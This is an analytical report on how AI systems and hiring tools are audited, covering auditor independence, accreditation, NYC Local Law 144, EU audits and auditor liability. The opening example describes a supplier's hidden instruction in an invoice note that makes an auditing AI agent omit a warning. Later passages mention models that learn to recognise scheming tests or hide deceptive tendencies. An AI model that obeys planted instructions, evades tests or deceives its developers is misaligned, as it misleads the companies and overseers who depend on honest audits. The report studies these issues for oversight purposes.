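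Ghanem and Al-Bander's main example is an AI agent that compares a company's purchase orders, invoices and delivery records and flags anything suspicious. A dishonest supplier hides an instruction in a note, which causes the agent to omit a warning. The company's internal audit team then checks the work with a second agent from the same model family, using logs that the AI provider controls. The second agent will read the same note and may well follow the hidden instruction too. The scores are 1, 0 and 1, so the overall grade is 0.

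Some invented but plausible figures show how little the second agent might add. Suppose each agent misses 10 per cent of faults. The chance that both miss the same fault is:

both miss = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

Here *p* is the miss rate and ρ is the correlation between the two agents' misses, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If the misses are unrelated, 1 per cent of faults get past both agents. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that 90 per cent of a same-family agent's misses share a cause with the first agent's, which makes ρ about 0.89. About 9 per cent of faults then get past both agents, so the second catches only about one in ten of those the first missed. If the audit team reports 60 per cent of what the second agent catches, the audit reveals about 6 per cent of the faults the first agent missed.

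Adding more agents helps less than one might expect. In one study that Ghanem and Al-Bander cite, nine AI judges from seven model families gave only about as much information as two independent judges. The formula for *n* equally correlated judges is:

independent judges = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

Nine judges are equivalent to two independent judges if the correlation between them (ρ) is about 0.44. At that correlation, a thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.3. That study concerned judges of AI-written text, so the figure may not apply to auditors.

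A better audit of the purchasing agent would use an outside firm, a different vendor's model and tamper-evident records. A program with no AI in it would match invoices to orders, so an instruction in a note couldn't change its results. This audit scores 2, 3 and 3. The remaining weakness is that the company still hires and pays the firm.

The three scores are more useful than the overall grade. An internal team with excellent technology (1, 3, 3) gets a lower overall grade than an audit that scores 2 throughout. But in Ghanem and Al-Bander's own model, the internal team catches and reports at least 52 per cent of every kind of fault included, while the other audit catches and reports only 46 per cent of some kinds. These percentages come from assumptions rather than measurements, and the model leaves out anything human auditors find for themselves. The scores also don't cover whether the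 auditor asked a good question.

The proposal identifies a real gap in ISO/IEC 42006, which has rules on impartiality but, according to Ghanem and Al-Bander, none on shared models or tamper-evident records. Financial auditing has a similar problem. A British regulator found that none of the six largest audit firms formally monitored how their automated tools affected audit quality.

The middle score could matter for frontier evaluators too. METR used free tokens from Anthropic to analyse data for its assessment of the company. If METR relied on Anthropic's models for important steps that nobody repeated by hand, the models might have missed problems that another company's model would have caught.

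### The field in 2022

The survey in *Who Audits the Auditors?* is a useful baseline because it came before most of these standards. Seven per cent of the auditors who answered used a standardised framework and set of tools, and most had built their own. An internal auditor at a social media company said in an interview that there were "literally no standards".

More than three-quarters of auditors assessed a system's accuracy or fairness and the quality of its training data, but only about half looked at whether people could report harm or appeal. Outsiders could rarely check this work. When the researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process, only seven supplied any documentation and four supplied results. Auditors often withheld this material because clients had insisted on confidentiality. The people whom several respondents named as the best in the field had all published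 at least one audit.

The 152 respondents, who included researchers and campaigners as well as auditors, agreed on goals more than details:

- 95 per cent wanted the law to require audits. Of all respondents, 53 per cent wanted this only for high-stakes systems and 42 per cent for every AI system.
- 82 per cent wanted mandatory disclosure of results, but they split almost evenly between full disclosure and key figures only.
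- 47 per cent wanted the law to define what an audit involves, and 53 per cent preferred standards and guidelines.

Most respondents were American, and the survey didn't systematically include community-led audits. It also predates the boom in general-purpose models, so it describes audits of decision systems better than it describes audits of frontier models.

### Accrediting auditors

Accreditation was unpopular in the same survey, where 75 respondents ranked it last of 13 possible policies. One worry is that it could become a rubber stamp. It could also exclude journalists, community groups and independent researchers, who have done much of the most influential work. ProPublica's reporters, for example, would probably not have had an auditor's licence in 2016.

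The survey's researchers still recommended considering accreditation, because many auditors doubted their peers' rigour. The two positions are compatible if accreditation applies only to particular jobs. A government could require a licence for anyone who signs a legally required audit, while leaving reporters and academics free to test whatever they like and publish the results.

Brundage and colleagues propose something similar for frontier AI. Their programme would start with a basic qualification in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and add endorsements in specialities such as biosecurity. People without accreditation could still do limited technical jobs on an audit. The programme would also train academics, who often have the technical skills but little experience of auditing. Training them could relieve the shortage of evaluators, though many academics will want jobs or funding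 from the companies they might audit.

By late 2026, accreditation was most advanced for certifiers of AI management systems, whom accreditation bodies can assess against ISO/IEC 42006. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) still describes this as a new market. The UK has published a roadmap for professionalising third-party AI assurance. For auditors who test AI systems themselves, Kim and colleagues described standardised training and accreditation as being at an early stage in June 2026. Illinois will start requiring audits in 2028, which leaves little time to develop them.

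### An oversight board for auditors

Accreditation at the start of an auditor's career doesn't show that their later work is good. The US dealt with this in financial auditing by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) after Enron and other scandals. The board sets standards for firms that audit listed companies, inspects their audits and can punish the firms.

Brundage and colleagues want a similar non-profit body for AI. It would set standards, accredit auditors, inspect their audits, and fine them or revoke their credentials. Final approval by a government would give the standards legal weight. The body could still pay more than a government agency, and so compete for staff. It could check an audit by giving a second auditor the same access and having them repeat the work, much as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

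AI companies or auditors could capture such a body, so the proposal includes several sources of funding and substantial board representation from outside both industries. It also suggests letting several governments appoint and remove board members. That would protect the body from any one government but could slow its decisions, and the proposal depends on the body keeping pace with the private sector.

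Respondents to the 2022 survey might not like the idea of a central body, since 73 per cent preferred to have separate agencies regulate audits in their own fields. Separate agencies make sense for decision systems, because a health regulator knows more about sepsis than a general AI board would. The case for a central body is stronger for frontier models, because a few companies sell the same model for use in medicine, hiring and most other fields.

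### Are audit methods too immature to standardise?

The strongest reason to wait is that nobody yet knows which tests work best. Davis and colleagues reviewed audits of how the parts of AI systems fit together and found new methods in more than 28 different forms. NIST cited the rapid pace of change when it decided not to prescribe detailed methods in its proposed draft standard on AI testing. A fixed test can also do harm, because developers will train their models to pass it, and official standards often take years to update while models change within months. Cathy O'Neil, who runs ORCAA, feared in 2022 that the law would define an audit too narrowly.

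A standard could fix the aims of an audit and let the methods change. For example, it could require an auditor to look for dangerous abilities with the best available techniques, publish the methods and explain any gaps, without naming a particular test. Brundage and colleagues take this approach, but they recognise that if standards are too loose, companies will shop around for an auditor who interprets them leniently.

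Many problems with audits also have little to do with test methods. A standard could already require evaluators to disclose who paid for the work, which version they tested and what the company removed from the report, without waiting for a mature science of deception in AI. Some measurements are mature enough to standardize too. The impact ratio has been in use since 1978, and its weaknesses are well known, so a standard for hiring audits could specify how to calculate it and how to report uncertainty for small groups.

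Requiring one particular test for scheming today could give a company an official pass for a model that had merely learned to recognise the test. Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring whether auditors who see the same evidence reach similar conclusions. If they usually disagree, it is probably too early to make the method compulsory. Auditors can also agree because they share a mistake, so researchers should check that the method finds faults they have planted.

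## Whether audits lead to correction

Correcting a fault found in an audit takes several steps, any of which can fail. The auditor has to describe the fault clearly enough for engineers to act on it, and the report has to reach people who can put pressure on the company. The company then has to change the system, and someone has to test the new version. If the company does nothing, someone has to penalize it.

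| Step | How it could fail for the interview program |
|---|---|
| Report | The auditor writes that there is "some bias" but not which applicants got wrong scores |
| Publication | The vendor keeps the report confidential |
| Company response | The vendor advertises the audit and leaves the fault alone |
| Repeat test | The vendor fixes the program for the auditor's recordings, and nobody tries new ones |
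| Sanction | The regulator never reads the report, or the fine is smaller than the cost of the repair |

Good auditors can still have little effect, because a finding can fail at any of the five steps. If each step worked four times in five, all five would work about 33 per cent of the time (0.8⁵), and two-thirds of findings would fail at some step. These figures are invented, and some repairs skip steps, for example when a company fixes a fault after reading a private report.

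### Retesting the companies in Gender Shades

The best-known evidence that publishing an audit can lead to repairs comes from a follow-up study to *Gender Shades*, the audit of software that guesses gender from faces. The auditors sent their results to IBM, Microsoft and Face++ in December 2017 and named the companies publicly in February 2018. IBM released a new version 66 days after the private notice, Microsoft after 189 days and Face++ after 190.

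*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test on the new versions in August 2018. It also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not covered.

| Product | Named in the first audit | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Same, August 2018 | Error on all faces, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
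| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

All three named companies improved most on the group their software had been least accurate for. Their overall accuracy also rose, so they didn't narrow the gap by making the software worse for everyone else. IBM and Microsoft both referred to the audit when they announced their updates, so the audit probably influenced them.

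The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker than it looks. Nobody had run this test on their products in 2017, so those products may have improved just as fast from a worse starting point. The researchers chose only these two companies, Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit and Amazon because it was selling face recognition to the police. Buolamwini had also led the first audit, so she was measuring the effect of her own work.

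The companies could also have tuned their software to this kind of photograph. They didn't have the test set, but the original paper gave enough detail to rebuild it. IBM built its own version and reported an error rate of 3.5 per cent for darker-skinned women, counting only answers that its software gave with at least 99 per cent confidence. The public would have had only that figure without the retest, in which the auditors counted every answer and found an error rate of 17 per cent.

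Fixing one fault can also create another. IBM built a more diverse set of training photographs from pictures that people had posted on the photo-sharing site Flickr without agreeing to this use. The repairs also covered only gender classification, and the following year NIST found large differences in face recognition accuracy between demographic groups.

Private cooperation can also lead to corrections. After Obermeyer and colleagues found racial bias in the software that chose patients for extra care, they contacted its developer, which confirmed the result on its own national data. Together they built a prototype that predicted both health and cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84 per cent. The prototype's results don't show how many hospitals switched to better software.

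### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using an automated tool to screen job applicants unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants who live in the city. Enforcement began in July 2023. The law was the first anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, so it has the longest record of any such law.

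Under New York City's law on automated employment decision tools, the auditor can't have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and can't work for the employer or vendor during the audit or have a financial interest in either. But the employer or vendor can choose and pay the auditor. The city has no list of approved auditors, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law.

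The auditor must calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but the law sets no minimum ratio. Under this law, an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

#### Why so few audits appeared

*Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright and colleagues, reports that 155 Cornell University students checked 391 employers for audits in late 2023, searching as job applicants would. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, and only 11 employers had published both. The students had up to 30 minutes for each employer and clicked through more than 15 pages on average, often without finding anything.

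An employer that hasn't published an audit may still be following the law. It needs an audit only if the tool's score is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrides a human's conclusion. A supermarket that gives an interview score and a manager's opinion equal weight doesn't need one. Employers make this judgement themselves and don't have to publish it. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that have published audits but can't tell how many of the others needed to. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them.

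Several auditors told Groves and colleagues (2024), in a companion study, that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post it. This can be rational, because the fine is at most $1,500 a day for a continuing violation, or $547,500 a year, and a low impact ratio could help an applicant win a discrimination case that costs the employer far more. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. It didn't answer the researchers' questions, and it may simply have stopped using the tool.

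The law did change some behaviour. One company said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City, though it still used them elsewhere. Whether that helped applicants depends on how fair the human recruiters were, and no one has to audit recruiters' decisions.

#### What the published audits leave out

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the Cornell collection were below 0.8. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covered more reports over a longer period and found that 53 per cent of 116 audits published by November 2024 had at least one ratio below 0.8. Part of the difference arises because the second figure counts audits rather than ratios, and a single audit can contain dozens of ratios.

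Gerchick works for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discriminatory hiring tools, but her team published its data and code. The team's larger concern was how little the audits could establish.

**Missing applicants.** In 83 per cent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. The city doesn't let auditors infer it, so they leave these people out. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by supposing that every unknown applicant belonged to one group, and that either none or all of them advanced:

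lowest selection rate = selected ÷ (applied + unknown)

highest selection rate = (selected + unknown) ÷ (applied + unknown)

Suppose the interview program advances 30 per cent of applicants from group A and 26 per cent (52 of 200) from group B. B's impact ratio is 0.87. If another 50 applicants are of unknown race, B's true selection rate could be as low as 20.8 per cent, if all 50 belong to B and were rejected, or as high as 40.8 per cent, if all 50 belong to B and advanced. Its impact ratio could therefore be anywhere from 0.69 to 1.36. In the real audits, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under such extreme assumptions. That share fell to 28 per cent when the researchers assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones.

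Like the federal guidelines, the city's rules let an auditor leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. In practice the exemption mostly removes Indigenous applicants, and auditors in the Cornell collection omitted a fifth of all ratios because of it.

For tools that give scores, auditors compare how many people in each group score above the median. This is usually the wrong cut-off, because few employers interview half of their applicants. Suppose 600 people from each of two groups apply, and 310 from the first and 290 from the second score above the median. The audit would report an impact ratio of 0.94. If an employer interviews only the top 100, and 65 of them are from the first group, the ratio at that cut-off is 0.54.

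An auditor can combine records from many employers that use the same tool, even if they hire for different jobs. An employer using the tool for the first time can rely on an audit that includes none of its own applicants. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) describes a Stanford study that found tools can pass such audits and still discriminate by race and role. Averaging across jobs is one way this can happen.

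If there aren't enough real records, auditors can use test data, and the city sets no requirements for it. Some auditors generated applicants' scores at random, so their audits didn't measure how the AI system scores people.

Ghanem and Al-Bander have a useful rule for such gaps, although they wrote it for audits of AI agents. Each important record should state which population it came from, what the auditor excluded, and why. Without that statement, the auditor can't generalize beyond what the record covers.

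Year-on-year comparison was also difficult. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 audit reports from 2023 but a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of them. Some employers or auditors had overwritten the old report by posting the new one at the same web address, and the city keeps no central collection of the reports.

#### What the enforcers did

The city relied mainly on complaints, and applicants had trouble making them. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's first two years of enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75 per cent of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's complaints line never reached the right agency. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain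 to the employer.

The agency had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving issues such as the auditor's independence, the data and where the employer had posted the results. City officials hadn't used their own formal procedure or consulted the city's technology office. All 32 companies had published something, so the review provides little evidence about employers that published nothing.

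The agency fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and part of another. It agreed to check audits more thoroughly and to ask for demonstrations of tools. But it declined to find out why it got so few complaints, to search for unreported violations, or to fully investigate the violations the Comptroller had found. It cited a lack of evidence of widespread non-compliance and its limited resources. The first reason is weak, since an agency that doesn't look for violations will have little evidence of them. Timko and Schmidt expect stricter enforcement, but they write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and benefits if employers also expect stricter enforcement.

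That may be changing. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a new research division, and that algorithmic decisions are among its priorities. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how automated hiring tools affect employees.

### Yearly audits of large platforms in the EU

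Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act avoids the worst gap in the New York law, because the European Commission decides who is covered and publishes the list. Each very large platform or search engine must commission and pay for an audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company met its duties under the Act, which include assessing and reducing the risks from its recommendation algorithms.

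The independence rules are stricter than New York's:

- The audit firm can't have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must agree not to do so for 12 months afterwards.
- It can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.
- Its fee can't depend on the result.

The platform still picks the auditor, so a lenient firm can still attract clients.

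An audit's overall opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. One failed obligation is enough for a negative opinion, so a negative opinion can mean anything from a missing detail in a report to a serious failure to protect children. Readers have to look at the separate conclusion for each obligation to see what failed.

If the audit opinion isn't positive, the auditor has to recommend changes. The platform then has a month to adopt a report that says what it will do and justifies rejecting any recommendation. It has to publish both this report and the audit report within three months of receiving the audit. It can remove confidential material from the public versions, but regulators get the full text. These requirements don't guarantee that the platform will fix the problems the auditor found.

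In the first reports, published in late 2024, auditors found failures and gave several large platforms negative opinions. This is some evidence that paid auditors don't always approve their clients. But many duties are vague. For example, the Act requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against risks, and an auditor without an agreed test of effectiveness may instead check whether the company followed its own process. Some auditors also declined to reach a conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, which were often the most important ones.

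The Commission can fine a platform up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover, a much greater threat than in New York, but it's harder to show that the audits have led to sanctions. The Commission opened its investigations of X, TikTok, AliExpress and Meta between December 2023 and April 2024, before the first audit reports came out. The audits didn't prompt those cases, including the one that ended in X's €120 million fine, though the reports may have given investigators useful evidence later. Now that ChatGPT falls under the Act, OpenAI will have to commission these audits too.

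### Meta's housing adverts

The US case about housing adverts on Facebook is probably the most complete example of an outside finding leading to a repair that was then checked. In 2016 ProPublica's reporters bought a housing-related advert that excluded people by race, and Facebook approved it. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) found a less visible problem: even when an advertiser targeted everyone, Facebook's software showed some housing adverts to audiences with a very different racial make-up.

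The Justice Department sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, and settled the case in June 2022. Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, which was the most the Fair Housing Act allowed but trivial for a company its size. The more important terms required Meta to stop using one targeting tool and to build a system to reduce the disparities.

Meta's system compares the people who could have seen an advert with those who did. If women make up 50 per cent of the eligible audience but receive 62 per cent of the views, the system adjusts its bids for advertising space to narrow the gap of 12 percentage points. Meta estimates race from names and locations.

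In January 2023 the two sides agreed on targets. By the end of that year, the gap had to be 10 points or less for 91.7 per cent of the covered adverts when measured by sex, and for 81 per cent when measured by estimated race or ethnicity. An outside reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, would check whether Meta met the targets. The court could settle disputes about what information Meta had to provide, and its oversight was to last until June 2026.

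This arrangement had most of what the New York law lacks: a pass mark, a review of Meta's own system instead of pooled or invented data, and a judge who could intervene. But the settlement came six years after ProPublica's test and required a federal lawsuit, so few faults will be handled this way.

The targets had weaknesses too. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) pointed out that the settlement counted views rather than people, so showing one woman the same advert five times could count as much as showing it to five women. It also allowed Meta to close a gap by showing fewer adverts to the favoured group. If men had 600 views and women 400, Meta could meet the target by cutting the men's views to 400, without showing women any more housing adverts. In the researchers' tests, the system did reduce disparities, but it raised the advertiser's cost for each person reached, so the same budget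 reached fewer people. Guidehouse's job was to check the agreed numbers, which did not measure whether more people had found homes.

### What AI laws require in December 2026

Most AI laws require companies to assess their own systems or to disclose whether outsiders helped.

| Rule | Status | Role of outside assessors |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Originally due in August 2026; the Commission proposed a delay | Usually none for hiring software; required for some biometric systems and medical devices |
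| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Developers must evaluate their models, but the Act doesn't say that an outsider has to do it |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary | Outside evaluation, with exceptions |
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Disclosure of how developers use outsiders |
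| New York, RAISE Act | Starts in January 2027 | Disclosure, much as in California |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Audits start in 2028 | An independent audit every year |

#### The EU AI Act

The EU treats hiring software as high-risk but lets vendors do the required assessment themselves. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving these vendors until December 2027 at the latest to comply. The delay would postpone useful duties, such as keeping technical records that an auditor could later examine. It would have less direct effect on outside auditors, since the vendors wouldn't need one with or without the delay.

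For the most powerful general-purpose models, the voluntary code goes further than the Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, in addition to their own testing. The two main exceptions are when the model is similar to one the company has already shown to be safe, and when the company searched early and couldn't find a qualified evaluator. The second could matter a lot while so few organisations can do this work. Signatories also agree to give some outside researchers free access to their models after release, and not to retaliate against those who follow the rules.

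The EU's AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, rather than relying on the companies' choices. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An expert appointed by the Office would depend far less on the developer than METR does on Anthropic.

#### American state laws

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that covers how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. When they release a new model, they must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer that involved none could apparently comply by saying so. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a false statement about catastrophic risks.

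An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law. Of the three states, only Illinois requires an independent audit, and its auditors only check whether developers follow their own procedures.

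### Do audits mainly improve a company's image?

Goodman and Trehu (2022) use the term "audit-washing" for weak audits that make a system look trustworthy without giving people good reason to trust it. Several of the New York audits are examples. One auditor gave a tool green marks throughout using only test data. A vendor wrote that its audit had made sure its screening wasn't influenced by "any biases", although the published version of the audit omitted basic information about the applicants. Another auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when the race or sex of most applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

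Such an audit can be worse than none. An employer that sees a pass may skip the hard questions it would have asked the vendor, and an applicant who suspects discrimination may assume that experts have ruled it out. When the New York law took effect, some news reports incorrectly said it required companies to prove that their hiring software wasn't racist or sexist.

Supporters of disclosure reply that publishing imperfect results still puts pressure on companies. Raji and colleagues credit outside investigations of algorithms with lawsuits, congressional hearings, and the withdrawal or redesign of several systems. Campaigners cited *Gender Shades* when they urged Amazon to stop selling face recognition to the police. In June 2020 IBM left the market, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended police sales. The companies acted at the height of protests against police racism, so the audits don't fully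 explain their decisions, but they had provided figures that supported the protesters' demands.

Evidence from outside AI gives less support to the idea that disclosure works by itself. Los Angeles began making restaurants display hygiene grades in 1998, and Jin and Leslie (2003) found that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20 per cent. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) repeated the analysis with better data, and the effect disappeared. A large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grades were introduced, and illness then also fell in neighbouring counties that had not introduced grades.

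Disclosure probably works best when people can compare named companies and switch between them. *Gender Shades* scored three competitors on the same test, and their customers were software developers who could change suppliers. Job applicants are in a much weaker position because few will find the audit, fewer will understand it, and those who need work may apply anyway. New York applicants can ask for another selection process, but the employer generally doesn't have to offer one. Disclosure also does little if the company controls what people see, as Anthropic did when it redacted much of METR's evidence.

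The critics are right about many of the New York audits, but that isn't necessarily a reason to stop publishing them. The public learned how weak the audits were because Gerchick's team and the Comptroller could check the published reports. A regulator could make the reports much more useful by collecting them in one place, requiring every employer that uses such a tool to file either an audit or a signed explanation of why it doesn't need one, and investigating low ratios. These changes would largely solve the *Null Compliance* problem, because outsiders could see which employers had claimed an exemption and why.

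### Making auditors liable

The New York law penalises employers but does not fine auditors who invent data. One proposal is to penalise auditors for bad audits. California's SB 1047 would have banned auditors from knowingly misrepresenting important facts in a report, with fines of up to $50,000 for a first violation.

A $50,000 fine would hardly deter an auditor from playing down a serious fault. In the earlier example of the firm auditing the interview program, doing so brought an expected gain of $125,000 and, with a 5 per cent chance of discovery, an expected cost of $50,000. The fine would add only $2,500 to that cost. If rejected applicants could win $2 million from the firm, the expected cost would instead rise to $150,000, and the firm would do better to report the fault. Raising the chance of discovery would also work, and would probably be fairer to auditors who made an honest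 mistake.

A certifier can be held liable for negligence, as happened after the French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. PIP had paid the German firm TÜV Rheinland to certify its quality system, and TÜV Rheinland did not test the implants. In 2021, eleven years after the fraud came to light, a Paris appeal court found the certifier negligent, which opened the way for many of the women with the implants to claim compensation. But the EU's highest court had ruled in 2017 that certifiers had no general duty to inspect the product or visit unannounced unless they had evidence that something was wrong. A firm that certifies an AI company's management system might make a similar defence if one of the company's models hurt people.

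Courts have long worried about making auditors liable to everyone who relies on their work. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to hold accountants liable for ordinary negligence to a lender who wasn't their client, because the possible claims had no clear limit. The problem would be worse for auditors of a frontier model with hundreds of millions of users. Few non-profit auditors could survive such a claim, and insurers might refuse to cover them. Only large firms that could afford lawyers would be left in the market, and they might write reports so full of disclaimers that nobody could rely on them.

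Some of the most serious risks also have no agreed test. If METR missed a model's hidden tendency to deceive its developers, a court would struggle to decide whether a competent evaluator would have caught it. Liability makes more sense for things an auditor can control, such as inventing data, testing the wrong version without saying so, hiding a payment, or claiming more assurance than the work supports. A legislature could cap damages for honest errors but not for fraud.

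The liability rule should also apply only to auditors who sign a report that a company uses to satisfy a law or win customers. Journalists and academics who publish critical findings already risk lawsuits from the companies they test, and a broader rule would give those companies another way to sue.
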